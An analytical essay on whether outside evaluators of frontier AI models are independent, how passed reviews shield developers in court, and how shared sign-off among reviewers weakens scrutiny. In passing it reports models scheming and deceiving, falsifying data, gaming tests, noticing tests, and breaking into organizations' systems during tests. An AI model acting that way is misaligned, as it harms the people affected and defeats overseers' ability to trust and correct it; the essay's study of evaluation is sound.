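METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and flatly answers no. The blogger adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that the free tokens it receives are worth millions of dollars, and that Anthropic could end its access at any time.

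SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organization. That programme received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. The suggestion that the money was always meant for METR is speculation, as the blogger nearly concedes. The comparison with accountants is more telling, because METR is not bound by anything like the rules for financial auditors, which address close personal and financial ties in advance, without requiring proof that a tie changed a report.

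Some people also move between AI companies and the government bodies that evaluate their models. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, where he serves on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticized the company's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

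That does not sound like a captured official, and OpenAI may be safer with him on the committee. His career mostly shows how few people have the relevant expertise. But his successors can see that a government job may lead to a seat on a developer's board, and some may not conclude from his example that developers welcome blunt criticism.

### CAISSI and the White House

Officials at CAISSI also face pressure from higher up in the government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its own offices. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics feared that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

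CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and a replacement resigned a few months later. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

The new arrangement may have been in preparation for months. According to Reuters, summarizing an October report by The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISSI. The report added that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under them.

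None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for industry capture. The centre's silence arguably harms the public, but there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding or that AI companies asked for the secrecy. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. From what is known so far, this looks more like political control, which is how Carrigan saw the MMS case.

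Political control can also make a review harsher. The administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, and a White House that manages the testers could use them against a company it disliked. It could also let a favoured developer pass easily while a competitor waited. Sovereign immunity would make either abuse harder to expose in court.

### Conflict rules and unwelcome findings

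One possible response is the cooling-off period used in financial auditing. Since 2002, American law has generally barred an audit firm from auditing a public company for a year after a member of its audit team takes a top financial job there. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people moving between AI developers and auditors in either direction. It also proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, new ways of paying auditors, and standard contract terms that would stop developers from choosing an auditor because it is likely to be lenient.

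Cooling-off periods have a drawback in a field this small. Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer, and after two years away some of their knowledge would be out of date. A two-year ban would also fail to prevent some of the moves that worry critics. Christiano, for example, left OpenAI about three years before he joined the government.

Developers have begun to set their own rules for evaluators' independence. When Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Anthropic's models. This shows that the rule's effect depends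 heavily on who decides what counts as dependence.

The best reply to the claim that METR is captured is that it has published criticism of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026).

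Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access, and the next review was awkward too. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have discovered the difference between the two versions without the access that critics say makes evaluators dependent.

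In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has criticized Anthropic's reasoning but has not had to tell the company that a model was too dangerous to use. Such a finding could cost a developer billions of dollars, and nobody yet knows whether an evaluator that reported one would keep its access.

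## Do developers use a passed review as a shield?

A company whose product has passed an outside review can cite the review to reassure the public or to defend itself in court. Vale and Boeing both cited reviews to reassure the public almost immediately after the disasters described earlier. After the Brumadinho dam collapsed in January 2019, Vale announced that TÜV SÜD had twice declared the dam stable in 2018. After the second 737 MAX crash that March, Boeing stated that the FAA had considered the "final configuration and operating parameters" of its MCAS software and found that the software met all requirements. But key FAA staff had not known about the late change to MCAS.

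Both companies had some role in the reviews they cited. No AI company has yet had to explain a disaster on that scale. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests, so an earlier outside review would have been a weak excuse.

### What AI developers tell the public

Developers usually publish a technical document, called a system card, with each major model. Some include findings too unfavorable to serve as a shield. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version, relying on its own evidence that further training had largely fixed the problem.

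The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was similarly frank. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in a few days of testing, but the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much without a lot more work. Anthropic included this caveat when it could have quoted only the favourable finding.

Launch announcements have more readers and less room for caveats. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said in its announcement that it had given early access to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and obtained independent assessments from Apollo and other firms, but it gave none of their findings. A reader would naturally assume that the testers were satisfied.

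In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with American and British government testers. CAISI had found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. The attack worked about 50% of the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The disclosure was useful, but it was also good publicity because OpenAI could report a fix, and companies have less reason to publicize flaws they can't fix.

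OpenAI's lobbying is the clearest evidence that a developer wanted a shield. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state AI bills. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The proposal would not have required developers to pass any particular test.

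Developers have since supported stricter checks that offer them less protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the release of a frontier model that fails testing "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews and state whether they disagree with the developer's main claims. That would make it harder for a developer to use a review as a shield, since the evaluator could correct the developer's flattering summary of it.

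The system cards look mostly like ordinary disclosure. Google's announcement used the evaluators' names more than their work. In its 2025 proposals, OpenAI openly sought legal protection, but in return for cooperating with the government rather than for passing a review.

### Evaluators' disclaimers and the public's trust

Evaluators have repeatedly warned against treating their tests as approval. The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and OpenAI wrote in its system card that taking part was "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system safe. It also said it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release models.

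These disclaimers are accurate, but they also protect the evaluator, because an institute that never calls a model safe can hardly be wrong about its safety. If the developer then tells the public that experts have tested the model, people may wrongly believe that somebody has vouched for it.

People tend to read too much into official approval even when it is real. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for a study published in 2011 and found that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, while 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

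There is less evidence about AI. In a survey of 302 people that Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues reported in 2023, a certification label significantly increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. The participants judged hypothetical uses, so the study doesn't show that labelled systems deserve the added trust. Labels eased worries about data more than worries about the AI's performance.

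### When official approval blocks a lawsuit

Approval fully protects a company in court only in certain circumstances. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show that this protection depends heavily on what Congress wrote.

Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst in his artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. A 1976 law bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that a jury verdict against the catheter's design would be such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

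The Court had earlier refused the same protection to most devices that reached the market through a quicker review, which took the FDA about 20 hours. How much protection a review gave therefore depended partly on how thorough it was. For comparison, METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic took roughly 1,100 hours of staff time and covered only how much AI was speeding up research.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), FDA approval did not shield a drug's maker from liability. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had not passed a clause for drugs like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without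 waiting for the FDA. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their products than the agency did.

AI developers are currently closer to Wyeth's position than to Medtronic's. Federal review is officially voluntary, no statute gives it precedence over state injury law, and a developer can add safeguards after the review ends. If the MONITOR Act became law, the effect of federal approval on lawsuits would depend largely on whether Congress included a clause like the one for medical devices.

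Without such a clause, a company can still use the weaker, ordinary compliance defence. Most American courts let a jury treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but the jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Some states have gone further. From 1996, Michigan protected drug companies from nearly all injury suits over FDA-approved drugs, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. It repealed that protection in 2023.

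A developer that sells to the government may have another defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Court held, 5–4, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
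- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The last condition encourages honesty, since a contractor that hides a danger loses the defence. But the defence would rarely cover a general-purpose AI model. The Court said that when an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens. An agency that buys access to a commercial chatbot is in much the same position. A developer that built a model to the Pentagon's specifications would have a better claim to the defence.

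Congress has also tied legal protection directly to certification. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can invoke a version of the contractor defence if the Department of Homeland Security has certified its anti-terrorism product or service, even when its customers are private. The law can protect those customers too. In 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 58 people at a concert. MGM had hired a certified security company for the event, and in 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM and its insurers later settled for about $800 million, so no court decided whether the Act protected MGM.

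### What a certificate is worth in California and Connecticut

California nearly gave certified AI developers a strong shield. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would originally have let private bodies designated by the Attorney General certify AI models. In return, developers would have been eligible for "certain legal protections", according to McNerney's office. The bill changed several times, and the legislature removed those protections before Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, although Weil had written in July that the bill had failed.

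CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. The table compares them with section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which sets up that state's pilot.

| Law or bill | Effect of a certificate or audit when a victim sues the developer |
| --- | --- |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage |
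| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
| SB 813, as enacted | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Connecticut pilot | Evidence the jury may hear, but only about harms the certificate covers |

Under the first version, a developer with a certificate would have won even if the jury thought it had been careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) therefore described the bill as providing "civil immunity". The presumption that replaced it was weaker than it sounds, because anyone suing for negligence must already prove that the defendant was careless. It might still have influenced jurors and persuaded some victims to settle for less.

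The enacted version barely changes the ordinary compliance defence. It also makes the audit relevant whether or not the developer passed, so a victim could show the jury an audit that criticized the developer. The law does not require anyone to hire a verifier, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating verifiers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion bill that creates a register of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared a separate Californian system of standards.

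Connecticut's pilot, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031, puts tighter limits on how developers can use the certificate. If a verifier has certified a chatbot's protections against encouraging self-harm, the developer can show the jury that certificate when a family sues over a suicide. It can't do so when someone sues because the chatbot helped a thief empty their bank account, since the certificate is irrelevant to that harm. The developer also can't use the certificate against the Attorney General or a state agency in an enforcement case.

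A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. Read literally, this exception cancels the whole rule on evidence, including the ban on using certificates against the state, so a developer that lied to its verifier might escape that ban and fall back on the ordinary rules of evidence. In its official analysis, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) instead interprets the exception as making the certificate inadmissible. A court would probably agree, since the legislature can hardly have meant to reward lying.

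The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. That is long enough to learn whether developers sign up, but probably too short to learn whether certificates affect verdicts.

### Does the promise of protection make developers more careful?

The main argument for a shield is that it gives developers a reason to accept checks they could otherwise refuse. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) explains that immunity could in principle encourage companies to be fully open about their practices, so that outsiders can prevent harm instead of assigning blame afterwards. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that developers would have to meet a standard above the industry norm to earn the protection.

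Weil objects that a shield gives a developer reason to do only what earns the certificate. How far this is true depends on how strong the shield is. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that its verifier doesn't require and that would remove a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. This table uses invented figures for victims' chances of winning.

| Effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning | Expected damages the safeguard would avoid | Worth $2 million to the developer? |
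| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | $6 million | Yes |
| Evidence only | 40% | $4 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 15% | $1.5 million | No |
| Complete defence | 0% | Nothing | No |

The safeguard is worth $10 million to the public in every row. A certificate that counts only as evidence, as in California and Connecticut, weakens the developer's incentive without removing it. A complete defence could still do more good than harm if the verifier required other safeguards that the developer would never have bought, but the outcome would then depend almost entirely on which safeguards the verifier required.

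Evidence from other industries is mixed. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel reported in 2024 that American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international safety standard, later had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than they otherwise would have had. The researchers tried to account for the fact that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. But the certificate gave companies no immunity, so the result supports certification more than it supports giving immunity to certified companies.

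Some of the extra care may last only while the inspectors are present. In 2017, Barnett, Olenski and Jena studied unannounced accreditation visits to American hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted during the weeks of the visits, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%. The differences are small, but they suggest that staff can do better than usual during an inspection.

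A lax certificate can also attract the companies that most need to look respectable. In 2011 Benjamin Edelman found that 5.4% of websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were untrustworthy, for example because they sent spam or spread unwanted software, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Sites with a seal from a stricter certifier were not more likely to be untrustworthy. A visitor who relied on the TRUSTe seal would have been misled, even if the seal didn't make any site behave worse.

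### Could a victim have no one to sue?

Victims would be worst off if the verifier were immune from lawsuits and the developer could use its certificate as a complete defence. The law on medical devices already comes close to this. After *Riegel*, a patient can rarely sue the manufacturer over the design of a fully approved device, and the discretionary function exception will usually protect the FDA from lawsuits over its decision to approve it. The patient may still have a claim against a careless doctor, or against a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules. In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss lawsuits over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart wires, which surgeons had implanted in more than 200,000 people before a recall. Medtronic still agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle the claims.

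None of the AI laws examined here would by itself shield both the developer and the verifier from liability. The FRONTIER Act's July version would make verifiers immune from most claims over catastrophes but would not protect developers for passing a review. California and Connecticut give a certified developer only mild protection, in the form of some helpful evidence, and give the verifier no immunity. The original SB 813 would have blocked claims against the developer, but its official summary contained no immunity for the certifier.

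If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's immunity and a state revived the complete defence in the first version of SB 813, victims of a catastrophe in that state might have no claim against either the developer or the evaluator unless an exception applied. That would require both protections to cover the same assessment, and a court might find that the federal law displaced the state's.

The more likely gap would arise from a single legal protection, immunity for verifiers. The women with PIP implants sued the certifier because the manufacturer was bankrupt. If an AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe, or if investigators could not establish whose model had caused it, an immunity clause would remove one of the few remaining sources of compensation. But a small verifier could not have paid much anyway, as the $2 billion example showed.

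The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry associations opposed an earlier version of the auditor register, writing that AI auditors should be "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct or negligence. They had an interest in making audits harder to require, but their point is sound, because if a court is going to give weight to a certificate, the auditor who issued it should face consequences for getting it wrong.

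### Rules against claiming official approval

American securities law forbids companies to present an official review as an endorsement. A company that sells shares to the public must first register them with the SEC, whose staff may review the documents for months. But it is a crime to tell investors that the SEC has therefore approved the shares or found the documents accurate, and the front of every prospectus must state that the SEC has done neither.

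A company can advertise a medical device as FDA-approved if the device went through the demanding process in *Riegel*. A company that has only registered with the FDA, or whose device took the quicker route, may not suggest that it has official approval. Until 1997, federal law prohibited companies from mentioning FDA approval in advertisements for drugs and devices, even if the product had been approved.

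Private certificates have less specific legal protection, though general law against deceptive advertising applies. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual checks of websites that continued to display its seals. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

SB 813 borrows part of the securities rule. California's agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria for verifiers are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system, but the law does not ban developers from claiming such an endorsement in their advertising. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* described Connecticut's certificates as "seals of approval", and many customers will probably understand them that way.

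Federal AI review has no equivalent of the prospectus notice either. A developer could truthfully announce that its model had completed government testing whether the testers had found nothing, found a problem or run out of time. While the testing framework remains secret, customers cannot tell which of these happened.

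## Does shared sign-off weaken responsibility?

Five named outside bodies and four private firms that OpenAI did not name tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026. OpenAI did not report that any of them had judged the model safe to release, but a customer who sees such a list may assume that at least one had.

Shared sign-off is approval given jointly by several reviewers, so no one reviewer is solely responsible for the decision. More reviewers should find more dangers, but each may search less carefully because others are searching too.

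### Who examined GPT-6 Astra

The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes each outside test.

| Reviewer | What it examined | A main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own staff | Every risk in the card | The model reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability |
| UK AI Security Institute | Behaviour in simulated hacking tests; ability to control or skip its written reasoning | Took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access |
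| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages | Attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, given 15 attempts |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and safeguards | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the previous model |
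| Four unnamed firms | Ways round the safeguards | Found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

OpenAI made the overall decision. Its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The outside bodies each answered a narrower question, often with heavy caveats. Apollo had three days, and the model showed awareness of being tested in up to half of its samples, so Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The British institute ran out of time to test whether the model could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and made no claim about how well the model could be monitored overall. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems if people used it for attacks.

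Some questions had no outside reviewer. OpenAI used its own evaluations to judge whether Astra could speed up AI research, and the card mentions no external check of the answer. The version that customers receive can also go without outside review. OpenAI fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before releasing the model in April, but the British institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

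The developer also chooses the reviewers. In September, Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). When a developer excludes a reviewer, the others have no duty to take over its work.

### Why people may do less in a group

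The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané coined the term "diffusion of responsibility" in 1968. In their experiment, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. They then heard a recording that sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed four others were.

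The victim's chance of getting help changed much less than these figures suggest. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of acting, and acted independently, the chance that at least one would go for help would be 84%, almost the same as with a single listener.

Later research supports the effect on individuals, though it depends on the situation. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that bystanders generally made a person less likely to help. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

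Research on "social loafing", the tendency to work less hard on a group task, is a closer comparison for AI evaluators than research on bystanders, because evaluators have contracts and weeks to think. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies in 1993 and found that the tendency was common, but weakened or disappeared when people expected someone to judge their individual contribution. An evaluator that publishes its findings under its own name can expect that kind of judgment. One that contributes a paragraph to a developer's report can partly expect it, since readers see its conclusions but little of its work.

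### Free riding in numbers

Economists reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if the members of a team share the whole result of their work, and nobody can observe each person's effort, no way of dividing the result will make them all work as hard as they should. A member who works harder puts in all of the extra effort but receives only part of the benefit, so each is tempted to free ride on the others.

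The earlier model of a single evaluator can show the effect if *E* now stands for the reviewers' total spending on tests, in millions of dollars. If they miss a danger, they must pay $50 million between them, the average public harm from a miss in that model. A lone reviewer then spends $1.61 million and finds 80% of dangers, as the public would want. If *n* reviewers split the penalty equally, an extra dollar of testing saves the reviewer who spends it only 0.1 × 50 × exp(−*E*)/*n* dollars in expected penalties. No reviewer spends more once that saving falls to one dollar.

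| Reviewers | Penalty for each after a miss | Total spending on tests | Dangers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 million | $1.61 million | 80% |
| 2 | $25 million | $0.92 million | 60% |
| 3 | $16.7 million | $0.51 million | 40% |
| 4 | $12.5 million | $0.22 million | 20% |
| 5 | $10 million | Nothing | None |

Holmström proposed that someone outside the team penalize every member heavily for a joint failure. If each reviewer has to pay the full $50 million for a miss, the group again finds 80% of dangers, whatever its size. That is no better than one reviewer would do alone, because once the group has spent $1.61 million in total, no reviewer gains by spending more. Two reviewers would also pay $100 million between them for a miss that costs the public $50 million. And the calculation fixes only the group's total spending, so one reviewer might do all the work, or neither will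 if each wrongly expects the other to do it.

All this assumes that the reviewers are interchangeable, so that any of them would find the same risks with the same money, which is plainly false of SecureBio's biologists and Irregular's hackers. When reviewers have separate tasks, none of them can rely on another to do its share.

Suppose two reviewers each take half of the possible dangers, and searching half costs half as much as searching all of them equally well. Each reviewer pays $50 million for a miss in its own half and nothing for a miss in the other. Each spends about $0.8 million and finds 80% of the dangers in its half. Together they find 80% of all the dangers for the same $1.61 million that a single reviewer would spend, and no miss costs them more than $50 million in total. The result is the same with five reviewers who each take a fifth.

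Separate tasks create a different problem because some dangers may be assigned to nobody. If a fifth of dangers fall outside every reviewer's area, the share found drops from 80% to 64%. The late change to the 737 MAX's MCAS software fell into such a gap between Boeing and the FAA. Astra's reviewers mostly had separate tasks, so gaps are probably a bigger worry there than free riding.

### When an extra safeguard causes the accident

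Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. Guards may relax because they expect others to stay alert, and an extra guard may be a thief or saboteur. In machines, an added safety device can cause an accident, as at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a metal plate installed for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. People who feel protected may also take bigger risks. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 partly because they trusted a backup seal, which failed along with the main one.

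An accident in AI evaluation fits this argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins at three organizations on a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, which left the test systems connected to the live internet. Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A single team could have made the same mistake, but Anthropic and Irregular had to agree on a setup, which gave them one more way to get it wrong. It is unclear which of them should have checked the connection.

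Outside testing also spreads access to dangerous versions of a model. SecureBio examined a version of Astra from which OpenAI had removed the biological refusals, because testers learn little about a model's biological knowledge when it refuses to answer. Every additional tester with such a version gives thieves another target, which is a reason to secure testers well and limit their number. But it does not follow from Sagan's argument that fewer reviewers are always safer.

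### Reviewers who miss the same things

A second reviewer adds little if it tends to overlook whatever the first one overlooked. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same danger 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the figure is:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

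Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a model from reliability engineering to work out how adding reviewers affects the share of dangers missed. Some misses come from something the reviewers share, such as the same AI model or software tools, and affect all of them at once. The rest are independent. In one example, all reviewers miss the same 11.1% of dangers, and each separately misses a tenth of the others, so a single reviewer misses 20%. Adding a second reviewer cuts this to 12%, compared with 4% if all misses were independent.

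| Reviewers | All miss the danger, if mistakes are unrelated | All miss it, with a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

After the second reviewer, adding more of the same kind is nearly useless. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that the correlation alone does not prove that the miss rate has a floor, and that 11.1% is the highest floor consistent with it. Even so, adding one reviewer with different blind spots could help more than adding any number of similar reviewers.

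They apply this to audits of AI agents, especially audits that use AI. They cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply to audits. But Astra's reviewers also used AI judges. SecureBio used a jury of models to decide whether some answers amounted to refusals. OpenAI used one of its earlier models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to judge whether Astra was gaming its tests, and a related model may share some of Astra's blind spots.

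Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology it shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore score 0 if it used the audited company's AI model and unverified logs. In one calculation, an internal team using an AI agent from the same model family catches and reports only 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed, even among the kinds it can detect. This figure is illustrative because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the input values rather than measuring them.

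People can share blind spots without sharing any technology. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, apparently because some inputs were hard for everyone. Similarly, a danger that nobody in the field has imagined is hard for every evaluator to catch.

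Shared tests have a similar effect. OpenAI tested Astra's virology knowledge on 322 questions from SecureBio, and the model scored 55.8%. SecureBio used its own virology test and reported 57.8%, excluding questions the model refused. The close match suggests that both ran the test competently, but if such questions are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone grow a virus, both were misled. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes describe the same test differently, so readers may also struggle to tell when two reports rely on the same one.

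Reviewers can also share evidence. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and added that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". But METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. If Anthropic's figures were wrong, METR would probably have repeated the error. METR was open about this. When METR (2026) published a similar summary for Mythos 5.2 in November, it directed readers to its longer October assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

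The hacking tests on Astra show what a second reviewer can add. Irregular saw no successful attacks on systems with all their defences in place. OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into the official release of a widely used browser after a total of 41 hours of work. Anyone who had read only Irregular's results would have underestimated the model. The two reviewers tested for the same danger in different ways, so they were less likely to miss the same things.

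### Second checks in medicine and accounting

Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence for adding a second reviewer. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram, and a third specialist or a panel settles disagreements. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined the available studies in 2008 and found that this arrangement detected somewhere between 2% and 15% more cancers than a single reader. It also led to slightly fewer women being called back for further tests.

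If each reader missed 20% of cancers independently, and the arbiter never overruled the one who was right, a second reader would raise detection from 80% to 96%, a fifth more. The actual gain is smaller because some cancers are hard for any reader to see and arbiters sometimes side with the wrong reader.

Evidence on double-checking medicines is weaker. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, but the second nurse worked independently in only 36 of those cases. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect. Where the rules required a check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Where a check was optional and nurses did one anyway, errors were less common, perhaps because those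 nurses were paying more attention.

A second nurse can still help catch errors. In a simulation that Amy Douglass and colleagues reported in 2018, 33% of pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of nurses checking alone. All of the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses alone. The two studies' results may differ because of how the second person checked. An AI evaluator that receives the developer's conclusions before starting its own tests is more like a nurse who hears the answer before checking.

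Joint financial audits are the closest parallel to shared sign-off. In France, companies that publish group accounts must appoint two audit firms, which sign one report. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies until 2005. Cédric Lesage and colleagues studied its abolition and found that joint audits had cost more without any detectable gain in quality. In 2012, Mikko Zerni and colleagues found better accounts among Swedish companies that chose joint audits, but these companies may already have been more careful. In a theoretical model from 2014, Mingcherng Deng and colleagues showed that pairing a large firm with a small one can reduce quality, because one may free ride on the other.

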